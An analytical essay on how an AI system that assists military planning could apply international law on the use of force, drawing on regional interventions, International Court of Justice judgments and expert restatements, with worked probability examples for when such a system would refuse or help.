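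Neither argument is convincing. It makes no difference to a ship's captain, or to Cuba, whether the OAS had ordered the American navy to act or only encouraged it. And because the United States could have vetoed the Soviet draft, the Council's silence was very weak evidence of approval. If silence counted as authorization, a permanent member could satisfy Article 53 whenever it liked by vetoing any resolution against it.

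The invasion of Grenada had an even weaker regional basis. On 19 October 1983 soldiers killed Prime Minister Maurice Bishop, and a military council took power. Two days later the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States decided to intervene. The organization was two years old and had seven small members, and it asked three non-members, the United States, Barbados and Jamaica, for help. American troops landed on 25 October.

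The organization's treaty provided for collective defence against external aggression, but no outside power had attacked Grenada. Decisions of its defence committee also had to be unanimous, and Grenada's new rulers had not voted for the invasion. The United States cited two other grounds, the danger to American citizens on the island and an invitation from the governor-general, Paul Scoon. Critics disputed whether Scoon had the authority to invite foreign troops and whether he did so in time. If he met both conditions, the invasion rested on consent and didn't need the regional vote. Otherwise, the vote could not replace the missing consent. The General Assembly condemned the invasion despite these justifications.

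### Liberia, Sierra Leone and approval after the fact

ECOWAS sent troops into Liberia's civil war in August 1990 without the Security Council's authorization. It cited a request from President Samuel Doe, but Niyo (2025), in *More Stick and Less Carrot*, notes that Doe had effectively lost control of the state by then. In November 1992, the Council commended ECOWAS for its efforts to restore peace.

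In Sierra Leone, soldiers overthrew President Ahmad Tejan Kabbah in May 1997, and Nigerian-led forces fought the junta in the name of ECOWAS. That October the Council authorized ECOWAS to enforce an embargo, but not to remove the junta. ECOWAS removed it anyway in February 1998, and the Council again responded with praise. Kabbah had asked for help while in exile, though Niyo finds the claims of consent fairly unconvincing.

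The wording of Article 53 seems to require prior authorization. But Graham notes that the Council has occasionally authorized force after a regional organization had already begun using it, and at other times has simply commended the organization. Praise for an operation's results is weaker than permission for further force, and neither is a finding that the original operation was lawful.

A planning system has to decide before anyone knows whether the Council will approve. It is safer to count later approval only from the day the Council gives it, and only for what it covers. A system that instead predicted the Council's reaction would in effect be predicting military success, because the Council tends to praise interventions that turn out well. From October 1997, a Nigerian system using the safer rule could have helped to stop arms shipments to Sierra Leone. It would have refused to help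 retake the capital unless it accepted Kabbah's request as valid consent. That refusal could have done serious harm by leaving a brutal junta in power while most governments still recognized Kabbah as president.

### Kosovo and "illegal but legitimate"

NATO bombed Yugoslavia from 24 March to 10 June 1999 to stop its repression of ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. The Security Council had called the situation a threat to peace and made demands of Yugoslavia under Chapter VII, but had not authorized force. NATO does not regard itself as a regional organization under Chapter VIII, and an alliance outside that chapter has no more power to authorize force than any other group of states.

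Franchini and Tzanakopoulos, in *The Kosovo Crisis*, found that NATO never offered a full legal argument. Its secretary general later listed factors the allies had considered, including Yugoslavia's defiance of the Security Council, the danger of a humanitarian disaster and the low likelihood of another resolution. The British government claimed a right to use force to avert a humanitarian catastrophe. France relied on the Council's earlier resolutions, and Germany's foreign minister said that NATO's decision "must not become a precedent". A system tied to NATO could have relied on the agreement of nineteen governments, but those governments had not agreed on a statement of the law.

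Two days into NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, Russia, Belarus and India proposed a resolution that called the bombing a "flagrant violation" of the Charter, including Article 53, and demanded an immediate halt. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Demand for Cessation of Use of Force* (1999), only Russia, China and Namibia voted for the resolution, and twelve members voted against it. Some NATO governments treated the result as support for their position.

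*Russia's Move To End Strikes Loses* (Miller 1999) reported that five of the twelve votes came from NATO members. The other seven are harder to dismiss. Slovenia's ambassador, for example, complained that the draft ignored Yugoslavia's violations and the Council's past silence about regional operations, but also said he would have preferred the Council to authorize the bombing.

A vote against condemning a use of force does not authorize it. Argentina and Brazil opposed the draft, yet a day earlier the Rio Group, a Latin American bloc to which they belonged, had expressed regret over the bombing and called it contrary to Article 53. In April the Non-Aligned Movement, which then had 114 members, called for an immediate end to all hostilities. When the bombing stopped in June, the Council authorized an international force in Kosovo, but it did not declare the air campaign lawful.

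In 2000 an independent commission, set up on Sweden's initiative, concluded that the intervention was "illegal but legitimate". Some prominent lawyers had already reached similar views. Bruno Simma argued in *NATO, the UN and the Use of Force* that NATO's threat of air strikes in October 1998 had breached the Charter, but that in a few terrible cases morality may leave no choice but to act outside the law. Cassese agreed in *Ex iniuria ius oritur* that the action fell outside the Charter.

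An AI system tied to the law would have to refuse to help with an operation that was illegal but legitimate. Its designers could add an exception for such operations, but then the system would have to make the moral judgment itself or accept its own government's. Simma also thought that illegal interventions do less damage to the law if they stay isolated. An exception in software would not stay isolated, because the system would apply it every time the conditions recurred, and other governments could copy it with looser conditions. A government that believes it must break the law to stop a massacre can still plan the operation with human staff. Planning may then take longer, and people may die as a result, but officials would have to take responsibility for the decision.

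### Consent given in advance

African states have tried to avoid the problem by consenting to intervention beforehand. Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, allows the Union to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity if its heads of state decide to do so. The article doesn't mention the Security Council.

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 53 still applies. Some argue that members consented to intervention when they joined, so it is not enforcement and needs no authorization. Niyo suggests that genuine consent takes the operation outside the ban on force, so it would not conflict with the Charter. Others argue that sending troops against a government that objects at the time is plainly enforcement, regardless of what it signed years before. In 2005 the African Union said that interventions should have the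 Security Council's approval, but that in urgent cases the approval could come afterwards.

The African Union has never used Article 4(h) to send troops. In December 2015 it planned a force of 5,000 for Burundi and threatened to invoke the article if the government refused. Burundi refused, and the African Union's heads of state dropped the plan the following month.

Svenja Raube's *An International Law Assessment of ECOWAS’ Threat to Use Force in Niger*, published by Just Security, takes the middle position that a treaty can provide valid consent in advance, but that a state may revoke it at any time. The Institute of International Law, an association of legal scholars, went further in 2011 and required a fresh request.

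Raube's rule is better for a planning system, because it gives the treaty some effect without letting consent given decades ago override a government's present refusal. But it weakens Article 4(h) in the worst cases, because a government committing genocide will revoke its consent, and the system will then need an authorization from the Council. Raube mentions a possible exception for governments that fail to protect their own people, but does not endorse it.

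ECOWAS has a broader clause. Article 25 of a protocol its members signed in Lomé in 1999 allows it to intervene when someone overthrows or tries to overthrow an elected government. Three crises show how it makes such decisions.

President Yahya Jammeh of The Gambia lost the 2016 election and refused to leave office. The winner, Adama Barrow, took the oath in neighbouring Senegal on 19 January 2017 and appealed for help. About 7,000 ECOWAS troops entered The Gambia within hours, and Jammeh soon went into exile. On 19 January, the Security Council had backed a political solution but had not authorized force. The operation therefore depended on Barrow's consent, although he controlled very little of the country.

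Niger was a harder case. Soldiers detained President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023. Four days later, ECOWAS leaders gave them a week to restore him and warned that their measures "may include the use of force", according to the organization's *Final Communique* (2023). The International Court of Justice has held that threatening force is illegal if using it would be. The Lieber Institute's *The Niger Coup and the Prospect of ECOWAS Military Intervention* applies this rule to Niger. An AI system asked only to plan a troop build-up in support of an ultimatum would therefore also have to assess whether the threatened invasion would be legal.

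On 10 August ECOWAS ordered its standby force to deploy, though it never sent the troops. The next day the chairperson of the African Union's Commission expressed "strong support" for ECOWAS's decisions in the *Communiqué of the Chairperson of the AU Commission* (2023). But in the African Union's *Communiqué* (2023) of 14 August, the Union's Peace and Security Council, which represents member states, only took note of the deployment order, asked for a study of the consequences and backed ECOWAS's diplomacy. A system told to follow "the African Union" could have cited either text, so its designers would need to name the organ whose decisions count.

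The December 2025 intervention in Benin was the easiest of the three cases. ECOWAS (2025) cited Article 25 of the protocol and ordered troops from Nigeria, Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire and Sierra Leone into the country to support the government. The government was still in office and had asked for help, according to *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria*. A request made at the time by a working government would have been enough to justify the deployment without the protocol.

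### Members, neighbours and dominant states

A regional organization's independence depends on which government runs the AI system. ECOWAS is a reasonable outside authority for Ghana, which cannot control it, but a much weaker one for Nigeria, its most populous member. Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, chaired the 2023 summit on Niger, and Nigerian aircraft bombed coup plotters' positions in Benin. A Nigerian system shouldn't treat ECOWAS's approval as strong evidence that a Nigerian operation is lawful.

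Members of a regional organization cannot consent to the use of force on behalf of non-members. Yugoslavia did not belong to NATO, so NATO's vote could not supply Yugoslavia's consent. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left ECOWAS in January 2025, so ECOWAS can hardly treat the 1999 protocol as their consent now. Collective defence is different because an alliance may defend a member against attack whether or not the attacker belongs to the alliance.

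A regional organization's refusal can be more useful to a planning system than its approval. If a government says it is acting for ECOWAS but ECOWAS has not agreed, the system should reject that justification. The government may still have another justification, such as its own right of self-defence.

### When two regional bodies disagree

On 16 September 2023, while Niger still belonged to ECOWAS, the military rulers of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger founded the Alliance of Sahel States. Mali's UN ambassador, Issa Konfourou, sent the alliance's charter to the Security Council with a *Letter dated 22 September 2023 from the Permanent Representative of Mali*. Article 6 of the charter treats an attack on one member as aggression against all and obliges the others to help, with armed force if necessary.

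Suppose ECOWAS had invaded later that month. A Nigerian officer might have asked an AI system to plan air strikes on the junta's main base, while a Malian officer asked another system to plan an attack on the Nigerian aircraft. If each system had followed its own bloc's decisions, both would have helped, and the war would have become worse with regional approval on each side.

The systems should instead assess the legal basis each bloc can offer. ECOWAS can cite Niger's advance consent, and the Alliance Niger's request for collective defence. Both arguments depend on who was entitled to speak for Niger. Bazoum had won an election, and the Security Council had called his government legitimate. General Abdourahamane Tiani, the junta's leader, controlled the country and had signed the Alliance's charter.

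Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that Bazoum could still speak for Niger and, if so, a 70% chance that the 1999 protocol was sufficient without a fresh request. Assume also that if Tiani could speak for Niger, his objections would have revoked the advance consent, and that Mali may help only if he could. The Nigerian strikes are then lawful with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so p, the probability that they are unlawful, is 0.58. The Malian attack is lawful with probability 0.4, so its p is 0.6. If false refusal and false compliance are equally bad, both systems refuse.

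Now suppose Bazoum smuggles out a clear request for troops. The doubt about the protocol no longer matters, and p for the Nigerian strikes falls to 0.4, so Nigeria's system helps and Mali's refuses. If false compliance is four times as bad as false refusal, the threshold is 0.2 and both systems still refuse.

Two opposing sides cannot both be using force lawfully, so their values of p add up to at least 1. If both systems use the same estimates and refuse above the same threshold, set below 0.5, at least one will always refuse. This is no longer guaranteed if each government chooses its own estimates. Nigeria and Mali would certainly have disagreed about who spoke for Niger, so their systems would have needed to take the answer from a body that neither bloc controlled. The best candidate was the Security Council's statement in support of Bazoum, but it was only a press statement, issued two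 days after the coup.

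## Judgments of the International Court of Justice

Nigeria's and Mali's systems would have needed a body that neither bloc controlled to tell them who represented Niger. For most legal questions, the natural candidate is the International Court of Justice. The General Assembly and the Security Council elect its fifteen judges for nine-year terms, and no government can veto a judgment. Permanent members of the Council usually have a national on the Court, but Britain lost its seat in 2017 and Russia in 2023.

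The Court also gives detailed reasons, which a planning system can apply to an operation before it happens. But the Court has decided little about when a state may use force, and nearly all of it is in four judgments and two advisory opinions.

### Nicaragua and the definition of an armed attack

The left-wing Sandinistas took power in Nicaragua in 1979. From 1981 the United States armed and trained rebels known as the contras, and in early 1984 it had mines laid in Nicaraguan ports without warning shipping. The United States said it was defending Nicaragua's neighbours, because Nicaragua was arming rebels in El Salvador and raiding Honduras and Costa Rica. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice rejected that defence by twelve votes to three. An American reservation prevented the Court from applying the UN Charter, so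 it relied on customary law.

The Court separated "the most grave forms of the use of force", which are armed attacks, from less grave forms, which do not trigger the right of self-defence. The two differ in scale and effects, and a "mere frontier incident" is not an armed attack. A state that sends armed bands across a border commits an armed attack if the same operation by regular troops would have been one. A state that only gives rebels weapons or logistical support does not commit an armed attack, although it may still be breaking the ban on force. Even at its peak, the flow of arms to El Salvador could not have justified the American campaign.

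A state may defend another only if the victim has declared itself attacked and asked for help. El Salvador first did both publicly in August 1984, almost three years after the American campaign began. The rule is one of the Court's easiest for a planning system to apply, because the system can require a dated declaration and a dated request, and refuse if either is missing or came after the operation.

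The Court also considered when a state is responsible for what an armed group does. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras and helped to choose their targets. The Court still did not hold it responsible for the contras' killings, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they happened. In 1999 the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test of "overall control", but the International Court kept its own test in 2007. So if a government wants to treat a militia's rocket attack as an attack by the militia's sponsor, a system that follows the Court needs evidence that the sponsor controlled that attack, not only that it supplied money and weapons.

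The Court added that the United States would not have lost its right of self-defence by having a further motive, if the other conditions had been met. A planning system therefore does not have to guess what a president really wants.

### Oil Platforms and the burden of proof

*Oil Platforms (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (2003) concerned two American attacks on Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq war. The first, in October 1987, came three days after a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. The second, in April 1988, came four days after a mine damaged the American warship USS *Samuel B. Roberts* and injured ten sailors.

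The United States had to prove that Iran had attacked it, so the International Court of Justice could reject the American defence for weak evidence without deciding whether Iran or Iraq had fired the missile. The satellite images were unclear. A Kuwaiti officer gave evidence ten years later, but he had only seen a missile pass overhead. Shipping organizations and trade publications had blamed Iran, but the judges could not tell where they had got their information. The Court repeated a warning from the Nicaragua case that many reports of the same fact may come from a single source. That warning also applies to an AI system that summarizes hundreds of intelligence reports and counts how many agree.

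The United States also asked for some discretion in judging what its security required. The Court answered that the requirement of necessity is "strict and objective" and leaves no room for discretion. It added that two facts did not suggest the attacks were necessary: the United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines but never about military activity on the platforms, and American forces had attacked one platform as a "target of opportunity".

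Iran still lost its claim, because the Court had jurisdiction only over breaches of a 1955 commercial treaty and found that the attacks had not interrupted any oil trade between the two countries. Some judges thought that the Court should not have discussed self-defence at all. An AI system that learned only the outcome of the case would judge the attacks lawful, even though the Court had found that they were not self-defence.

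### Attacks by armed groups

In 2003 the General Assembly asked the Court about the barrier Israel was building in the occupied West Bank. Israel cited self-defence against Palestinian armed groups. In its advisory opinion of July 2004, the Court described Article 51 as covering an armed attack "by one State against another State", and noted that Israel had not blamed a foreign state. It added that the threat came from territory Israel controlled. The opinion can be read broadly, as meaning that no state can claim self-defence against a group acting alone, or narrowly, as concerning only attacks from occupied territory. Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected that nothing in Article 51 limits self-defence to attacks by states.

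The following year, in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, the Court declined to say whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. Uganda had sent troops deep into the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1998 and said that it was defending itself against rebels based there. The judges found no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government was behind the rebels' attacks, so Uganda had no right of self-defence against Congo. Roscini (2026) points out in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* that the judges also considered it unnecessary and disproportionate for Uganda to seize airports and towns many hundreds of kilometres from its border.

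The Court's cases support a limited rule for a planning system. It should refuse to help seize a distant airport in response to border raids, and it should refuse to help attack the host state's own forces unless that state is responsible for the group. The cases do not settle whether the government may raid the group's camp just across the border. The Court has neither endorsed nor squarely rejected the "unwilling or unable" theory.

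### Nuclear weapons and the survival of a state

In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court found that using them would generally violate the law on how wars are fought. But it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on the paragraph containing these findings, which was adopted on the president's casting vote.

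Roscini reads the opinion as distinguishing ordinary self-defence from self-defence by a state whose survival is in danger, and thinks an AI system would have to tell the two apart before recommending nuclear weapons. But the Court could not conclude whether using them would be lawful even in the second case, so it did not give permission. A frightened government will also find it easy to believe that its survival is at stake. The harms of wrongly refusing and wrongly complying are both about as large as they could be here, so a planning system should not decide the question.

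### A mine, a warship and three naval bases

Suppose a mine in an international strait damages a frigate and injures nine sailors, but kills nobody. Divers find two more mines nearby with serial numbers from a neighbouring state's stock. The neighbour is at war with a third country, and both have been laying mines in the strait. The frigate's government asks its planning system for strikes on three of the neighbour's naval bases. These facts are close to those of the mining of the *Samuel B. Roberts*, so the Court's reasoning applies almost directly.

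The system first has to assess who laid the mine. In *Oil Platforms*, investigators had also found matching serial numbers, but the Court called them "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", partly because both sides in the war were laying mines. The system therefore needs to estimate whether the Court would find the neighbour's responsibility proven, which may be unlikely even if the neighbour probably laid the mine. The Court also looked for evidence that Iran had aimed its mines at the United States in particular, which is hard to show because a minefield can damage any ship that sails into it.

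The government might then want to search the neighbour's waters for more evidence. The Court ruled on such a search in its first case, *Corfu Channel*, after mines off Albania killed more than forty British sailors in 1946. It held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and gave no warning. But it also found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping Albanian waters to collect the mines as evidence. The system should refuse to plan a similar search.

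The Court left open the possibility that mining a single military vessel could be grave enough to justify self-defence. It did not treat the mining of the American-owned *Texaco Caribbean* as an attack on the United States, because the ship sailed under another flag.

To judge whether a strike is necessary, the system should check whether the government has protested about the bases, whether minesweepers and convoys could protect shipping, and whether the neighbour is still laying mines. If the mining is over, a strike looks like retaliation. The system also needs evidence that these three bases are connected to the mines.

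Striking three bases would almost certainly be disproportionate. The Court compared the whole American operation of April 1988, which destroyed two Iranian frigates and other vessels and aircraft, with the damage to one warship that had not sunk and had lost no crew. It found the response disproportionate. A planning system should also compare the whole operation with the harm that prompted it, so that officers cannot get the three strikes approved by requesting them one at a time.

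Roscini reports that most scholars would instead compare the response with what is needed to stop the attack. On that view, hitting all three bases might be proportionate if minelayers left each of them every night. The Court seemed more interested in how the response compared in size with the attack, so a system that follows the Court should give relative size some weight.

The table uses invented probabilities that the Court would find each test met, given that it found the earlier tests met. Multiplying across a row gives the probability that the operation is lawful, and p is the probability that it is not.

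| Plan and evidence | Attribution | Gravity | Necessity | Proportionality | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bases; serial numbers only | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Above 0.99 |
| Three bases; film of the neighbour's crew laying the mine | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| The minelayer alone, on its way to lay more; same film | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.56 |

Better evidence barely strengthens the case for the original plan, because striking three bases would still be excessive. Attacking only the minelayer is much easier to justify, but if false refusal and false compliance are equally bad, the system still refuses to help because p is above 0.5. If the estimate for gravity rises from 0.6 to 0.7, p falls to 0.49 and the system helps.

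### Does the gravity threshold leave victims without a remedy?

The Court's critics think the minelayer case shows the problem with the gravity threshold. A hostile state could damage one ship a month, keep each attack small, and never give its victim a right of self-defence. Sir Robert Jennings, the British judge, made a related objection in his dissent in the Nicaragua case. The UN never acquired the troops that the Charter's drafters had planned for, so he thought it dangerous to define self-defence narrowly when nobody else would come to help.

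The rule is hardest on weak states. The Court held that other states have no right to a "collective" armed response to acts that fall short of an armed attack. A small country whose patrol boats cannot catch the minelayer therefore may not ask an ally's navy to attack that ship.

The threshold's defenders reply that it keeps skirmishes from turning into wars, and that the victim can still protest, impose sanctions or go to the Security Council. The Court also said that lesser uses of force could justify "proportionate counter-measures" by the victim itself, but did not decide whether these could include force. Bruno Simma, then a judge of the Court, argued in *Oil Platforms* that they could. In his view, a state may, for example, use limited force to stop hostile acts against its ships, but may not launch the larger response that an armed attack would justify.

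Simma's position answers much of the criticism and would suit a planning system. The system could help the frigate's navy stop the minelayer and still refuse to help bomb the bases. But the majority did not adopt Simma's position, so designers who want this rule would have to add it openly, before any crisis. The rule would also not help the small country that needs an ally's support.

### What the Court has left open

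The Court decides only what it needs to decide, so several important questions remain open.

- May a state strike first? In the Nicaragua case neither side relied on an imminent attack, and the Court said that it "expresses no view". It therefore gives no answer about the half-fuelled missile battery.
- Can small attacks add up to an armed attack? In *Oil Platforms* the Court considered a series of incidents together and found that they still fell short. This suggests that a worse series might qualify, but the judgment does not indicate how much worse.
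- When is a cyber operation an armed attack? The Court has never ruled on one. Its 1996 opinion applies the Charter's rules to "any use of force, regardless of the weapons employed", so malware that bursts a dam presumably counts. Malware that only wipes a bank's records is much harder to classify.
- Can an armed group commit an armed attack without a state behind it? By contrast with the Court's silence, Graham's manual has seven rules on attacks by such groups.

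These are also the questions that governments argue about most. A system that took only settled rules from the Court would often have no rule to apply.

### Which governments the Court can reach

The Court depends on states' consent, and Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that still accepts its jurisdiction in advance. France withdrew its acceptance in 1974, and the People's Republic of China and Russia have never accepted it in advance.

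The United States accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction in 1946. When the Court ruled in November 1984 that it could hear Nicaragua's case, the United States called the ruling "clearly and manifestly erroneous" and soon stopped taking part. In October 1985 it gave notice that it was withdrawing its acceptance. The Court went ahead, and in June 1986 it told the United States to stop its unlawful acts and pay reparations. The UN Charter lets the winner of a case ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did so, and the United States vetoed the resolution in October 1986. A new Nicaraguan government dropped the case in 1991.

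Some cases still reach the Court through treaties, as *Oil Platforms* did. The United States announced in 2018 that it was leaving the treaty Iran had relied on.

Under Article 59 of the Court's Statute, a decision binds only the parties, and only in that case. The Nicaragua judgment therefore does not formally bind even the United States in later conflicts. In practice the Court follows its earlier decisions, and in *Oil Platforms* it quoted the Nicaragua judgment repeatedly. A judgment's effect in a country's own courts depends on that country's constitutional law.

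These limits matter less for an AI system than for a government bringing a case to the Court. Designers can build the Court's rules into a system without anyone's consent, and the system can apply them to operations that will never come before the Court. The difficulty is political, because a government that walked out of the Court when it expected to lose is unlikely to build the Court's judgments into its own planning software.

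### Ukraine v. Russia

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and said, among other things, that it was stopping a genocide in the east of the country. Neither state had accepted the Court's general jurisdiction, but both were parties to the Genocide Convention, which lets parties bring disputes about it to the Court. Two days after the invasion, Ukraine asked the Court to find that no genocide had taken place and that Russia's claim gave it no right to use force. On 16 March the judges ordered Russia, by thirteen votes to two, to suspend its military operations immediately, but Russia ignored the order.

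Eighteen days is very fast for a court. The main judgment in *Oil Platforms* came more than fifteen years after the attacks. But the General Assembly acted even faster, condemning the invasion two weeks before the order.

In February 2024 the Court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over most of Ukraine's case against Russia. It reasoned that invoking genocide in bad faith as a pretext for war would not in itself breach the Genocide Convention, and that Russia had not consented to a case about the UN Charter. The Court kept only Ukraine's request for a finding that Ukraine had not committed genocide. The order to suspend operations had rested on the dismissed claims, so it probably lapsed with them.

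A Russian planning system that treated the Court's orders as prohibitions would have refused to help with the war in Ukraine from 16 March 2022. It might have started helping again about two years later, when the Court ruled on jurisdiction, unless its designers had specified that such a ruling does not make a war lawful.

A system that used the Court's rules would have done much better, because it could have refused on the first day of the invasion. Russia told the Security Council that it was acting in self-defence and helping two breakaway "republics" in eastern Ukraine, which it had recognized three days earlier. Under the Nicaragua judgment, a request for help has to come from a state that has suffered an armed attack, and almost no other government had recognized the republics as states. The march on Kyiv was also disproportionate if Uganda's seizure of airports far from its own border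 was.

### Can an AI system predict the Court?

For the open questions, designers could have the system estimate how the Court would rule. The Court has only six main decisions on force, whereas Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues had 584 cases when they built a model in 2016 to predict judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Modern language models don't need hundreds of examples, because they can reason from the judgments as a lawyer would, but it would be hard to check whether they did it well. The six decisions are already in their training data, so a test on those would mostly measure memory, and new cases on force come perhaps once a decade.

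The judges also disagree with one another. The three who dissented on self-defence in the Nicaragua case came from the United States, Britain and Japan, and a casting vote decided the opinion on nuclear weapons. A third of the seats come up for election every three years, so a prediction based on today's judges may be wrong by the time the court hears a case.

The holdings also depend heavily on their facts. The Court rejected the American claim about the *Samuel B. Roberts* "in view of all the circumstances", which included doubtful evidence and the ship's survival. The judgment offers much less guidance for a case in which a ship sinks with its crew.

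Roscini objects more generally that necessity and proportionality are too abstract and dependent on context to translate into computer code. This argument is strong against a system built from fixed rules and numerical thresholds, but weaker against a language model, which can discuss whether a warning might have worked without reducing the question to code. The model's answer may still be wrong or vary with the wording of the request.

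Designers could test for both problems by having retired judges of the Court decide invented disputes without seeing the model's answers, then comparing the results. The test should include several versions of each dispute that differ in one fact, such as whether the warship sank. If the judges split on a question, a confident prediction from the model would be a reason to trust the model less.

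## Rules restated by panels of experts

The International Court of Justice has never decided whether a state may strike before an attack begins, or whether an armed group can commit an armed attack without a state behind it. Several groups of specialists have tried to answer both questions by restating what they take the existing law to be, often in numbered rules that a planning system could apply.

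States have no duty to follow a restatement. Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice requires the judges to apply treaties, custom and general principles of law. It also lists court decisions and "the teachings of the most highly qualified publicists of the various nations", meaning writers on international law, but only as "subsidiary means" of finding the rules. A restatement is therefore evidence of law that states have made elsewhere, and it is only as reliable as the evidence its authors collected. The International Law Commission advises caution with such writings because some authors describe the law they would like and some reflect their own countries' positions.

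### Who wrote the Virginia-Georgetown Manual

Graham presented the Virginia-Georgetown Manual in November 2024 as the first detailed manual on when states may use force, modelled on existing manuals on how they fight. It has 56 rules with commentaries. Yoram Dinstein of Tel Aviv University and John Norton Moore of the University of Virginia began the project in March 2018. They asked specialists to write papers on separate topics. Each paper was to propose five to ten rules and rely as far as possible on treaties, UN resolutions and state practice instead of scholarship. The group debated the papers at two meetings in 2019, and a smaller drafting committee turned the results into one text.

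In May 2023 the committee consulted government representatives, who took part on the understanding that they were not endorsing anything. It then revised the text and added many footnotes on state practice. Graham lists the experts but not the representatives or their governments, so readers cannot tell who asked for which change.

Dinstein withdrew after the redraft of August 2023 and died some months later. The manual does not explain why he withdrew. In his textbook, he accepted force against an attack already under way but not against one that had yet to start. That view fits Rule 33, on missiles already launched, better than Rule 34, on imminent attacks, but it doesn't establish why he left.

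The twelve experts came from ten countries, with two each from the United States and Canada and one each from Austria, Belgium, Britain, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway. Two had been their countries' most senior military lawyers. After Dinstein left, the drafting committee consisted of three Americans, a Canadian and a Briton. The other experts could comment on the final draft, but the manual presents the rules as the committee's views.

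### Five other texts

*Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States* (Wilmshurst, 2005) sets out seven principles of self-defence, usually called the Chatham House Principles after the London institute that published them. They came from a questionnaire sent to a small group of British academics and practitioners, and do not necessarily represent every participant's views.

The Institut de Droit International (Institute of International Law) draws its members from many more countries. Its *Present Problems of the Use of Armed Force in International Law* (2007) is a resolution of ten short paragraphs on self-defence. On the same day, the Institut de Droit International (2007) adopted a second resolution under the same title, on humanitarian action.

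The Bethlehem Principles of 2012 are the work of one person, Daniel Bethlehem, who had recently been the British Foreign Office's chief legal adviser. They cover only self-defence against armed groups. The second edition of the Tallinn Manual, published in 2017, came from nineteen experts convened by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia. Only a few of its 154 rules on cyber operations concern self-defence.

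The International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018) came from a committee of 38 members of 21 nationalities. It discusses the arguments on each question instead of stating numbered rules, and the association's conference only "took note" of it.

| Text | Force against an imminent attack | Self-defence against an armed group acting alone | "Unwilling or unable" | Rescue of nationals | Humanitarian intervention without the Security Council |
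|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilmshurst | Yes, if waiting would make defence impossible (Principle 4) | Yes, if the attack is large-scale (Principle 6) | Yes, as a last resort (Principle 6) | Left out (note 8) | Left out (note 1) |
| Institut de Droit International | Yes, if "manifestly imminent" (paragraph 3) | Yes, in principle (paragraph 10) | Not mentioned (paragraph 10) | Not covered | Left open (Article VI of the second resolution) |
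| Bethlehem | Yes, judged on several factors (Principle 8) | Yes (Principle 1) | Yes (Principles 11 and 12) | Not covered | Not covered |
| Tallinn Manual, cyber only | Yes (Rule 73) | Yes, for most of the experts (Rule 71) | Yes, for most of the experts (Rule 71) | No rule | No rule |
| International Law Association | Unsettled, leaning towards yes (B.2.b) | Still debated, leaning towards yes (B.2.c) | Only as part of necessity (B.2.c) | Only in response to an armed attack (B.2.d) | Controversial (A.1) |
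| Graham | Some state practice supports it (Rule 34) | Yes (Rule 37) | Yes (Rule 39) | Yes, within limits (Rule 53) | No (Rule 55) |

The first column does not show that Wilmshurst and the Institut de Droit International differ over what "imminent" means. Wilmshurst asks whether any further delay would leave the state unable to defend itself, and takes into account how grave the attack would be. The Institut requires an attack to be "manifestly imminent" and leaves mere threats to the Security Council. If the neighbour's missiles are half fuelled and this is the last chance to destroy them, Wilmshurst's test probably permits the strike, but the Institut's probably doesn't unless there is plain evidence that a launch is about to follow.

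Bethlehem's test is looser. Its factors are the immediacy and probability of the attack, its likely scale, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern, and whether it could be stopped later with less harm. Designers have to give the system the whole test, because the word "imminent" alone provides little basis for a judgment.

The restatements also differ on how serious an attack must be to justify self-defence. Wilmshurst rejects the Court's gravity threshold and counts any use of armed force as an armed attack. The Institut de Droit International keeps the threshold, but lets the victim of a smaller attack take "strictly necessary police measures" to repel it. That would probably allow a frigate to stop a minelayer, but not allow strikes on the minelayer's home port.

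### The "unwilling or unable" theory

Governments rely on this theory when an armed group attacks them from another country whose government has not agreed to foreign military action. Its supporters trace it to the *Caroline* dispute. In 1838 Sir George Arthur, who governed Upper Canada, wrote that the American authorities "were either unwilling or unable" to prevent attacks from their side of the border. The modern argument goes like this:

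1. Article 51 gives states a right to defend themselves against an armed attack, and does not require the attacker to be a state.
2. Force in self-defence is lawful only if nothing else will stop the attack.
3. If the host state stops the group, or lets the victim do so, the victim doesn't need to act without permission.
4. If the host state will do neither, or can do neither, force on its territory may be the only way to stop the attacks.
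5. So the victim may then use force there, against the group.

Graham adds several conditions in Rule 41. The victim must normally seek the host state's consent first, unless asking would be futile or would warn the group. The victim must also expect further attacks, since it may not use force as punishment. It may target only the group and its bases, not the host state's own forces or buildings.

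Suppose rockets from a militia's camp kill thirty people across a border, and the attacked country's air force asks its planning system to plan a strike on the camp. A system that followed the manual would check whether anyone had told the host government about the militia, because a government that doesn't know of a group cannot be "unable" to stop it. The host government may also choose how to stop the militia. If its army has surrounded the camp and the rockets have stopped, the system should refuse, even if the attacked country would have preferred an air strike. The system can help if the rockets are still falling weeks later.

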